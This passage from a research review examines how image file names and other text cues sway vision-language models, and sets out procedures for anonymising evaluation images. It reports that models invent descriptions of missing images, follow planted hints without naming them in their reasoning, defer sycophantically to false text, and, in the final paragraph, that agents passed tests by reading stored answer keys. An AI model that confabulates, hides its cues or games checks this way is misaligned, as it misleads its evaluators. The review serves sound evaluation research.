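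Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 categories and raised it in five, compared with asking the ordinary question without mentioning the missing image. The researchers suspect that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is there. In a test of file names, adding "make your best guess" only to the no-image condition may set the baseline too low.

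Mentioning the benchmark's name also raised accuracy. A file name such as "mmmu_pro_0042.png" contains no label, but it identifies the benchmark, which could help a model recall the question. No one has tested this with file names, but the possibility is a reason to name files with random letters instead of the dataset's own numbering.

On a well-designed test, models can answer very few questions without the image. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Reviewers rejected 85% of the drafts, leaving 522 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, solved 53.6% of them, while people solved 93.1%. Without the picture or video, GPT-6 Astra solved 6.6%, and it solved only four tasks on every one of its three attempts.

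Most of these blind successes were on questions with two possible answers, where GPT-6 Astra chose one and made up details to support it. The other tasks were harder to guess because it had to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. An open question about the animal in a photo should have a low no-image baseline for the same reason, unless most of the photos show cats.

### Descriptions of images that aren't there

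Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes a missing image without signs of doubt. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories, and sent them with no picture attached. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind that evaluations often use raised the rate for most models to 90–100%.

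The invented images were also biased toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any image. Diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common overall, although a normal result or no diagnosis was among the most common single answers.

These results matter for file names because software can lose an image without warning. If a test harness fails to attach a photo but still sends the name "cat.jpg", the model may describe the cat's fur and whiskers, and the tester may mark the answer as correct. ChatGPT's description of the Martini Hotel may be an example, since ChatGPT apparently wrote it from a typed file name and one sentence.

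Smaller open models have the same weakness. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that, before being trained to decline, they answered as if the picture supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases where it was blank or wrong. Training one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decline cut the rate on blank images from 73.9% to 0.4%. The rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4% when the image was wrong but similar in kind to the right one, so a model that has learned to recognise blank images may still answer questions about wrong ones. The training also increased the model's refusals of questions about valid images from 2.6% to 14.8%.

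*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that when a model is given an image, its answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image. The paper therefore compares answers given with and without the image. An obvious alternative is to ask the model for its reasons.

### Do models name the hints they use?

Researchers test this by planting a hint that points to a wrong answer and reading the reasoning whenever the model switches to that answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions without pictures. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, which it did in 69.7% of cases. The rate depended on the hint:

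| Hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The metadata tag is the hint most like a file name, because it is technical text that gives an answer without reasons. But its label, "answer_key", makes it more conspicuous than "dog.jpg". A second method of judging the same cases gave 60.4% for this hint, and the overall rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

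A rougher count based on keywords found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the instruction to select exactly one answer may have encouraged short replies. Either way, people who see only the final answer miss most of the mentions. So the fact that o3 listed only visual reasons in its reply about the beach in Cape Verde is little evidence that the file name played no part.

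#### Hints beside and inside pictures

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran a similar test on vision-language models, using 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. Some cues were text, such as a sentence naming an answer or asterisks around an option. Others were visual, such as a hint written in the picture or a thicker outline around one object.

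Models without reasoning training, and those trained to reason by copying examples, almost never reported using a cue. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward, did so much more often. These models still mentioned text cues more than visual ones, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of an outline. Models reported using the background to tell water birds from land birds in photos, but none reported relying on gender when judging hair colour in photos of celebrities.

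The researchers suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. A file name is explicit text and often a reasonable clue, so models might mention it fairly often, but this is conjecture. The researchers also found cases where a model's reasoning pointed to the right answer before the model abruptly chose the hinted one. If a model in a test of file names described a cat and then answered "dog", that would be a similar warning sign, even if it never mentioned the file name.

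Someone who doesn't know about the hint can easily miss its influence. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems shown entirely in an image, so the hint was the only information in the text. A second model then read their reasoning. It could often find a hint in reasoning-trained models' work when it was looking for one, but when it had to judge only whether they had relied on text or image, it often mistook their long, fluent reasoning for visual analysis. Ordinary models gave shorter explanations that mentioned hints less often but contradicted the image in ways that were easier to spot.

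One of the four hints, a line from a file called "debug.py" that pointed to an answer, resembled the incidental text that software produces. It had the weakest effect of the four. File names might also have less influence than a direct statement, although "dog.jpg" is much easier to interpret than a debugging message.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also made small test runs on current models, with misleading marks in the picture and a misleading sentence beside it. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without these cues:

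| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Followed and named a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Comparing pictures | 19 of 22 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Colours of polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Comparing pictures | 19 of 21 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Colours of polygons | 15 of 36 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Colours of polygons | 20 of 42 | 20 |

On recoloured photos, GPT-6 Luna never followed the cues, and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 2 of 49 cases. The samples are too small and the test procedures too different to rank the models. The results do show that current models can follow a false cue without mentioning it, and that the same model may mention a cue in one task but not in another.

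A model can mention a cue in its explanation and still follow it. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a warning to a written hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the hint no less often, but it mentioned the hint in 38 of the 43 cases where it followed it, up from four without the warning. An explanation can also mention one cue and omit another. Given both a written hint and marks in the picture, the model followed them 49 times and mentioned only the written hint in 35 of those cases. A model might likewise mention a caption but not the file name.

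### What a list of visual details proves

A model's list of visual details is weak evidence that it used them to reach its answer, because models can produce the same kind of list without an image. Even when it has an image and describes it accurately, the model may have taken its answer from the file name and then described features that fit.

Experiments that alter the reasoning support this caution. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), models reasoned in a mixture of text and image extracts. Changing the text altered their answers considerably, but changing the image extracts had almost no effect. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 recoloured photos with misleading cues and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the reasoning it had written when there were no cues. It got 30 of the 50 right with that reasoning, 38 with only its earlier answer, and one with the reasoning after the answer was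 removed. The visual reasoning did little without the answer, though much of the remaining text was generic.

An invented example shows why a mention of the file name is stronger evidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the picture or the name decided an answer. The model lists visual details in 95% of its explanations when the picture decided and in 90% when the name did. Such a list raises the probability that the picture decided only from 50% to 51%:

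0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Now suppose the model gives the name as a reason in 40% of cases where the name decided and in 5% where it didn't. A mention raises the probability that the name decided to 89%, while silence lowers it only to 39%:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39

A model's mention of the file name is especially convincing evidence that it used the name when the picture couldn't have supplied the information. o3 dated the photo taken near Reno to the minute and cited the time in the file name. It couldn't have worked out the minute from a view of a snowy mountainside. Mentioning "cat.jpg" beside a clear photo of a cat is weaker evidence, because the model could have recognized the cat from the picture alone.

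Even when a model mentions a cue, the cue may not have influenced its answer. The model can bring it up in order to reject it, as o3 did with the false coordinates in Bangkok, or compare it with an answer it has already reached. An explanation that omits a cue is not necessarily all false, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the model may have considered both the file name and the animal's ears but mentioned only the ears. A more direct way to find out whether the answer depended on the name or the photo is to send the same photo under another name, and the same name with a blank picture.

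## Why do models follow the text, and when is that a mistake?

If a model answers "dog" for a cat photo named "dog.jpg", it may have failed to recognise the cat, or it may have recognised the cat but followed the file name anyway. Following the name can be reasonable, because people who name a photo after an animal usually name the right one. No one appears to have traced a file name through a model's internal computations, so the evidence on causes is indirect and comes mostly from studies of captions, longer passages and pictures of unusual things.

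### What models learn from text on the web

Developers train vision-language models largely on pictures paired with text that appears alongside them online. An influential early example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs. Given N pictures and N texts, CLIP had to find the N true pairs among the N × N possible ones (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The task is solvable only because web text is usually related to the picture beside it. A model that learns from such pairs may come to treat any nearby text as a description of the picture.

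File names turn up in this kind of data. Radford and colleagues considered using YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos, but many of its "titles" were automatically generated file names such as "20160716_113957.JPG". When they kept only photos with an English title or description in natural language, about 15 million remained. A name like this gives a date and time but doesn't indicate what the photo shows, so a model could learn from it that some names are uninformative, unless such names are filtered out of its training data.

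Other collections take their text from the alt text on web pages, which some websites fill in with the file name. Wagtail reports that, on sites built with its software, the share of images with a likely file name as alt text fell from 29.9% to 13.7% between 2024 and 2026. *WIT* (2021), a Wikipedia dataset, leaves out alt text containing ".png" or ".jpg". *LAION-5B* (2022) used a different filter, which dropped pairs of images and English text with a similarity score below 0.28. That filter would probably remove "IMG_4821.jpg" but might keep "golden_retriever.jpg" if the photo showed one.

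*BLIP* (2022) notes that alt text on the web often doesn't describe the picture accurately, and proposes generating new captions and removing text that doesn't match. After this filtering, a model trains on fewer mismatched pairs than the web contains, which could make it rely on text too much. This is a plausible explanation for filename priming, but no one has tested it. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on data with many false file names, and compare their follow rates.

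#### More text than pictures

Most vision-language models start from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, argue that this imbalance may explain what they call "blind faith in text". Suppose the training data contain N examples of pure text and M examples with pictures, and let ε stand for the error that comes from learning both kinds together. In their analysis, the limit on the model's error includes these terms:

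- for pure text: ε × M / (N + M)
- for text with pictures: ε × N / (N + M)

If there is nine times as much pure text, the first term is 0.1ε and the second is 0.9ε. But these are upper limits that hold under certain assumptions, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean more errors. The researchers didn't test the idea by training models on different proportions of text and pictures.

They did show that further training can change how much a model relies on text. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, some of which paired a picture with correct, false or irrelevant text. With false text, fine-tuning raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photos from 28.7% to 71.3%, while an instruction to focus on the image raised it only to 34.3%. When no text was added, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about two points. The model's design therefore doesn't fix how much it relies on text, but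 the success of fine-tuning doesn't show what originally caused that reliance.

### Expectations about what is usual

Language training also teaches a model that horses have four legs and strawberries are red. These expectations could explain why models miscount legs and stripes in altered pictures, or the vision encoder might have lost the detail. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations using three small models that almost never counted the legs of altered animals correctly. They trained a decoder to redraw each picture from the image tokens in the model's final layer. Annotators found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photos, so it is unlikely to have added the extra legs.

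So the information had survived, although the models' answers didn't reflect it. This is true of coarse features such as the number of legs, but not of fine texture, which was lost in the redrawn pictures. A decoder may also extract information in a way the model never learned.

Models sometimes follow the picture instead of their expectations. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Five models answered such questions correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the picture showed the normal colour. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% when it showed the wrong colour, because the models often reported the colour in the picture. Li and colleagues' results suggest why the two studies point in different directions. The models they tested tended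 to follow the picture for colour and size, but tended to follow their expectations for counts, weights, places and times.

A file name could strengthen such an expectation. For example, "strawberry.jpg" might make a model more likely to call a blue strawberry red. But when a photo of a cat is named "dog.jpg", the name itself is the wrong answer, so general expectations explain less of the resulting error.

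The form of the evidence seems to matter too. Li and colleagues gave models the same unusual facts either as a picture or as a sentence. When told to use this evidence, the models did so 73.9% of the time for sentences and 45.7% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time with both. The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the fact directly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) avoids part of this problem by presenting the same passage as typed text or as a picture of that text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could copy out the pictured passages almost perfectly, so poor reading can't explain why models used them differently from the typed versions.

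### Visual detail without a ready word

A file name gives the model a word, and models handle visual details much better when they have a word for them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a point in one picture and asked models which of four points in another picture matched it. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others did not, such as the joint between its handlebars and stem. The researchers repeated the test with common shapes and random squiggles, and with the faces of celebrities and of people who don't exist.

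The table gives results for Qwen3VL-8B, and guessing would score 25%. For the last column, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the marked areas and chose the closest match, instead of using the model's answer.

| What the model had to match | Answered directly | Reasoned step by step | Internal match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Parts without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
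| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Things without names were harder to tell apart even in the model's internal representations, so part of the problem is perception. But the gap between the internal match and the model's best answer was also wider for them. It was 29 points for squiggles and almost zero for common shapes. The internal scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best. Reasoning in words made the squiggles harder, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions of them.

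The researchers then tested their explanation by training models in two ways. Teaching a model made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training it directly on the matching task worked even better, and its internal states then showed less sign of distinct names than after it was taught the made-up ones. Models can therefore learn to compare pictures without going through words, but ordinary training seems to favour the shortcut of using words.

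This suggests that a false file name will have more influence when the model has no word for what the image shows, such as an obscure breed of dog or an unfamiliar machine part. Testers could check this by comparing switch rates for familiar and unfamiliar objects that the model can match equally well from the picture.

A related explanation is that pictures and language organise information differently. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two photos of city streets that a vision model gives a similarity of 0.96, while a language model gives their captions only 0.44. Models whose vision and language parts matched better also made fewer mistakes on several visual tests, although this is a correlation. The researchers also caused a failure deliberately by leaving a concept out of the data that connects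 the two parts. The combined model then failed to recognise the concept, although each part had learned it. Neither result involved a conflict between a picture and a text, so they are only loosely related to the question about file names.

### Training to please users

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* extends the term to "contextual sycophancy", in which a model gives a wrong answer because a caption or other outside text contradicts the picture. A file name that the user chose could have the same effect.

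The term describes a behaviour without establishing its cause. The study tested six finished models and did not compare versions from before and after training on ratings. It also found that the wording of the text matters a great deal. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of questions about odd pictures correctly when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false text, and 68.0% on 100 of these pictures when GPT-4o wrote it. A general tendency to agree with any text would not explain this difference. Deference remains a plausible cause of filename priming, but it has the least evidence behind it.

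### Following a conflict inside a model

One way to study how open models use pictures and text is to measure attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) found that open models gave relatively little attention to the picture when counting objects. More specific prompts improved counting in altered photos, but attention moved mainly to words the models had already written. Those prompts also asked for the coordinates of each leg or star, which would have made the replies longer and given the models more of their own words to attend to.

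Attention shares are therefore hard to interpret. They show a correlation between where attention goes and how well a model does, and averaging over the whole model can hide a few components that determine the answer. To find out what causes an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, applied both approaches to a case very close to a false file name. They paired, for example, a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Simple classifiers recovered both labels from the models' internal states with high accuracy, and other classifiers detected almost perfectly, by the final layers, whether the picture and caption agreed. Yet the models often answered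 with the wrong label. Some favoured the caption, while InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the picture even when the question was about the caption.

The researchers also measured which label stood out more in the models' final layer. The difference predicted accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.94. They then intervened in Qwen2.5-VL by multiplying the output of a single attention head, one of the many small units that move information between tokens, by ten:

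| Question: what is in the picture? | Pascal VOC photos | CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% | 34.5% |
| Head that promotes the picture | 96.3% | 47.5% |
| Head that promotes the caption | 73.5% | 24.8% |

The two heads affect which label the model gives, but the effects are modest, and the score on CIFAR-10 stayed low. The images in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, so the caption may often have been the clearer source.

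*Beyond Modality Preference* describes a more recent method that gives stronger control. The researchers ran a model on the picture alone, the text alone and both together. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a picture-only or text-only run into the combined run, and measured how much the answer shifted. Using 10 examples, they picked the 30 most influential of more than 1,000 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they raised these heads' attention to the picture and lowered it for the text, the share of answers that matched the picture rose from 47.3% to 79.5%. Doing the same with 30 random heads had almost no effect. The opposite adjustment made 86.8% of answers match the text.

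Similar heads affect conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge. When Lietzow and colleagues switched off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in their models, 68% to 96% of the answers that had correctly relied on knowledge changed to match the picture, while at most 7.5% of the answers that already relied on the picture changed. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also reports that a small set of heads can move answers in either direction. These experiments show where in a model a conflict is resolved, but not why training led it to be resolved that way. Conflicts between a picture and its file name may involve different heads.

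The order of the input may also matter. In many of these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a file name could change how the language model processes the picture only if the name comes first. In either position, it could change how the model uses the result. Deng and colleagues found that putting the text first made one model, Phi3.5, follow the text more often, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

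### When following a name is rational

Suppose a photo could show only a cat or a dog, and the two are equally common. The photo is unclear, but it favours a cat by 20 to 1. Its name is "dog.jpg", and names in this collection are right 95% of the time. Someone would therefore choose this name for 95% of dogs and 5% of cats, so the name favours a dog by 19 to 1. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine evidence, says to multiply the odds:

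cat : dog = (20 : 1) × (1 : 19) = 20 : 19 ≈ 1 : 1

The probability of a cat is about 51%. Answering "dog" is hardly worse than answering "cat", and the best reply would mention the conflict. If the photo is clear and favours a cat by 1,000 to 1, the result is very different:

cat : dog = (1,000 : 1) × (1 : 19) ≈ 53 : 1

The probability of a cat is now about 98%, so answering "dog" is an error. A file name would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to outweigh a photo this clear. This kind of reasoning would also lead a model to reject Bangkok coordinates for a photo of an Andean farm, as o3 did.

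The calculation assumes that the photo and the name are independent sources. If someone named the file after looking at the same blurred photo, the name adds much less. The name is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong labels. If a wrong name for a cat is equally likely to be any of ten other animals, only 0.5% of cat photos will be named "dog.jpg". The name then favours a dog over a cat by 190 to 1, which easily outweighs the unclear photo.

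#### What changes in a test

In a test, the experimenter may assign the file names without regard to what the pictures show. The model should then ignore the name, and the unclear photo still favours a cat by 20 to 1. But the model doesn't have this information unless it's in the prompt. If it answers "dog", it may be applying a rule that works well outside the test.

File names that are right half the time can be informative when there are more than two possible labels, though with only two they are worthless. With ten equally likely labels and wrong names spread evenly, the label in the name is nine times as likely to be correct as any particular other label. A tester who wants the name to be irrelevant has to choose it independently of the image or tell the model to ignore it.

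Models respond somewhat to the strength of the evidence, as Barua and colleagues showed with blurred pictures. But Deng and colleagues found that when LLaVA-NeXT-7B's answer from the picture alone differed from the text, the model followed the text almost equally often whether the text was correct (86.3%) or false (85.5%). The prompts had warned that the text might be wrong. A model that weighed the sources well should have followed correct text more often than false text, because its own reading of the picture was more likely to be wrong when the text was correct.

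A tester could check whether a model weighs file names sensibly by telling it how reliable they are. In one prompt, the tester would state that 95% of the names in the folder are right, and in another, that the names are random. A model that combined the evidence well would follow false names less often with the second prompt, especially on unclear photos. If a model followed them equally often with both prompts, it would be ignoring information that should change its answer.

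### "It followed the name, so it did not see"

A model could recognize a cat in an image and still call it a dog because it followed the file name or misinterpreted the question. The wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the cat.

At the strongest blur tested in *Beyond Modality Preference*, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 65.1% of questions correctly from the picture alone. When a text contradicted the picture, only 3.2% of its answers matched the picture. So on roughly 60% of the questions, the model could get the right answer from the picture but didn't give it when the text disagreed.

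The same point applies to file names in the invented test of 200 images. The model gave the false label from the file name for 84 images. It had got 60 of these right under random names, so it must have been able to recognise all but a few that it had guessed by luck. It may have failed to recognise the other 24.

It is harder to tell when a model has misread the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it, using the instruction "Name the animal you see". Six of them answered "dog" in all 50 trials. The study treats this as text overriding the picture, but the word was part of the image, and the instruction didn't specify whether it counted. "What animal is drawn here? Ignore any writing" would have been a fairer test of whether the models recognised the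 cat.

#### How to tell the explanations apart

Four checks can help, although none is decisive:

| Check | If the model can't see the cat | If it sees the cat but defers | If it misreads the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a clearer photo | Follows the name less | Follows it less, if it weighs the evidence | Little change |
| Ask it to use only the picture | Still can't identify the cat | May or may not help | Should answer "cat" |
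| Ask for a description before giving the name | No cat in the description | Describes a cat | Describes a cat |
| Read its internal states | Little or no sign of a cat | Signs of both animals | Signs of both animals |

Using a clearer photo can't show whether a model follows the file name because it sees poorly or because it sensibly relies on the text when the image is unclear. In either case, a clearer photo should lead to fewer false answers. Poor vision is an unlikely explanation if the model recognises a sharp photo under a random file name but still answers "dog" when the name wrongly says "dog".

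In *Beyond Modality Preference*, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to use only the picture raised its picture-based answers from 47.3% to 61.1%, so some of its earlier answers reflected a choice of source rather than an inability to see. A failure is less informative because its cause is unclear. Li and colleagues' models also had trouble ignoring a picture when told to, which suggests that they are poor at following instructions about which source to use.

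Asking for a description first works only if the model writes it before it receives the name. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* shows why, using 499 pictures of odd scenes and false text that described something more ordinary:

| What the model did | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the picture alone | 26.3% | 56.2% |
| Answered with the false text | 7.9% | 77.8% |
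| Described the picture without the text | 49.7% | 48.3% |
| Described it with the text, then answered | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Described it without the text, then answered | 84.2% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's descriptions contained the right answer far more often than its direct answers did, so poor vision can't fully explain its low score with the text. Its final answers improved by about 20 points when it received the text only after describing the image. Some of the gain came from the second step, where the prompt included an instruction to prefer a confident description over the text. Qwen3-Instruct did best when it received everything at once, although that prompt also included an instruction to prioritize the picture. Asking for a description first therefore helps show what a model can see, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from following the text.

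A model's internal states provide the most direct evidence of what information is available to it, but only developers and users of open models can read them. If a classifier finds "cat" in those states, the information reached them. Only an intervention can show whether the model could use it, such as strengthening the picture's influence and checking whether the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

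### People are swayed by words too

People often reply that humans make the same kind of mistake. Li and colleagues cite Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who described perception as inference guided by what people already believe. In the Stroop test, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. They can see the ink colour clearly but find it hard to ignore the word.

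The comparison supports the conclusion that a model influenced by a word may still be able to see the image. It is weak evidence about whether people and models are equally easy to mislead. In the Stroop test, people are slower when the word conflicts with the colour, but they still usually name the right colour. They also did far better than models at counting features in altered pictures, although the problem there was expectations rather than captions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same photos with the same true, false and random file names, and the same information about where the names came from.

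A model that follows the file name "melanoma.jpg" over a clear picture of a harmless mole has made a mistake, just as a doctor would have. Even if people followed false names equally often, that might make the model's mistake understandable, but it would be no reason to count the answer as correct in a test of vision.

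## How can an evaluation keep file names from giving the answer away?

The safest way to test vision is to give the model no file name. Testers can't always do this, because an agent needs a path to open an image and a test harness may add one without the tester noticing. The backup is to use meaningless names, which reveal nothing about the answer if the model sees them. Several research groups have renamed their images for this reason. Renaming doesn't remove other clues, such as the size of an image or the wording of the question, but the evidence on those clues bears only indirectly on file names.

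### The procedure

1. Copy the images to a new folder with a neutral name, such as "images". Keep the originals where the model and its tools can't reach them.
2. Shuffle the list of images, then give each one a random name.
3. Record each new name, the original name and the correct label in a separate file, called a manifest. Only the scoring program should read it.
4. Remove the metadata and save all the images again in the same format, dimensions and quality.
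5. Print the exact request that the model will receive, and search it for labels, original names and folder names.
6. Check for remaining leaks before the main test.
7. Publish the steps along with the results.

Ten random letters make a good file name, but among 2,000 such names about one will contain "cat" by chance. Leaving out the vowels prevents this. Testers also shouldn't compute a file's new name from its old one, because an agent with a copy of a public dataset could repeat the calculation.

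Removing metadata can turn some photos sideways, because many cameras store the rotation in an EXIF field instead of rotating the pixels. The tester should apply the rotation to the pixels first. Resaving an image as a JPEG also discards some detail, which could matter for a faint line on an X-ray. Saving it as a PNG loses nothing, although a PNG made from a JPEG keeps the marks of the earlier compression.

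A multiple-choice question already contains the labels, so the search in step 5 should check whether the correct label appears anywhere else, such as in a line that the harness adds. The tester should print the request again after any change to the software. If a commercial service hides the final prompt, the tester can give the image file a nonsense name and ask the model what the file is called. A correct reply shows that the model receives file names, but a wrong one doesn't prove that it doesn't.

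### Three studies that hid their labels

The fast radio burst benchmark followed most of these steps. Besides the neutral names and the separate list of labels, *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* describes a neutral folder and untitled plots that all have the same dimensions and colour scale. The researchers also varied the level of background noise in every class so that overall brightness wouldn't reveal the answer.

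The researchers gave the same anonymous names as the plots to the data files for SwinYNet, a specialised detector that they compared with the vision-language models. SwinYNet probably couldn't have used a word in a file name, but the shared names let them match the systems' answers plot by plot. With these controls, a label in the file name can't explain why Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, classified 94% of the 2,000 plots correctly.

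*Limitations in Chest X‐Ray Interpretation by Vision‐Capable Large Language Models* (2025) used 247 chest X-rays from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers randomly assigned them new names, from "00000000.png" to "00000246.png", so that online searches couldn't connect the original names with diagnoses. Even an original name that doesn't contain a diagnosis can be a risk, because it can be used to look one up.

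A model can still remember a public image from its training data after the file is renamed. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* found that accuracy on the photo dataset ImageNet was about 14 points higher for one group of images that had leaked into a model's training data than for images that hadn't. The leaked images may also have been easier, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference. Avoiding this problem requires new, unpublished images.

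In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image generators for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, then had other AI models read the times on the resulting images. Access to the requested time might have biased a model's reading of an ambiguous dial, so Cazzaniga hid it by copying each image under a random six-character code into a neutrally named folder, removing the metadata and saving the image as a JPEG. The models received shuffled batches of 13 images that mixed generators, scenes and types of request. They reported where the hands pointed, and the analysis compared those positions with the requested time only afterwards.

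Two readers put 96.0% of the dials in the main study in the same category, so they were consistent, but they could still have shared the same errors. Giving the copies coded names also couldn't remove clues in the images themselves. In one condition, the generators received a drawing of the correct clock positions and some of them copied its flat style, so a reader might have noticed that these images were different.

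### How renaming can fail

Suppose a tester names 100 cat photos "img_001.jpg" to "img_100.jpg" and 100 dog photos "img_101.jpg" to "img_200.jpg". The names contain no words, but the rule "above 100 means dog" gets every label right. A model that sees only "img_150.jpg" can't know this rule. But if the prompt includes solved examples, such as "img_012.jpg" for a cat and "img_163.jpg" for a dog, the model could guess that 150 is more likely to be a dog. An agent that gets feedback after each answer could work out the rule even faster.

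File names could easily have given away the diagnoses in the chest X-ray set, which included 20 cases of acute pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), 20 of enlarged hearts and 30 normal images, among others. If the researchers had numbered the images in the order they list the diagnoses, every name below "00000020.png" would have meant pulmonary oedema. They prevented this by numbering the images randomly.

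#### Folders and public identifiers

A folder called "dogs" reveals the answer wherever the full path appears, whatever the files are called. The folder name can also appear in a web address or the name of a compressed archive.

Some public identifiers contain a lot of information. Each microscope slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, has a barcode that identifies the institution, the patient and the slide. Zhang, Kang and colleagues used these barcodes to compare training and test sets for vision-language models in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026). One widely used training set, WSI-Bench, contained between 83% and 100% of the patients in each of four test sets.

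In one pair of training and test sets, no patient appeared in both, but every institution in the test set also appeared in the training set. Renaming the files would hide the barcodes but wouldn't remove this overlap, and the pixels would still carry traces of each institution's stains and scanners. The original identifiers are worth keeping in the manifest because no one could have traced the overlap without them.

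#### Size, format and order

An image's dimensions or format can reveal where it came from, and the source may predict the label. In one of Toufah and colleagues' sets of mammograms, the dimensions gave away the labels. An agent may see a file's size in bytes in a folder listing, but a model that receives only the decoded picture does not. Even then, the width and height can affect how many visual tokens the picture becomes, and heavy compression leaves visible marks.

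Saving every image at the same size helps, but it can leave traces of the original dimensions. If the tester adds borders to make all the images square, the width of the borders still shows the original shape. Enlarging small images makes them blurrier than the rest. The best solution is to collect the images for all the classes from the same source.

The order of the images can leak the label even when the file names don't. Kisel tested models that received several ImageNet pictures in one request. Qwen3-VL scored 77.0% when each batch contained pictures of a single class and 63.5% when the order was random. GPT-4o's score fell from 86.0% to 75.8%. A model that recognises one picture in a same-class batch can guess that the others show the same thing. Sending each image in a fresh session avoids this.

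#### Agents that can look around

If an agent can list a folder, search for other files or open the manifest, it can find the correct answers with a few commands, and the test is useless even when the image file names don't give the answers away. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports agents that passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was about 68%.

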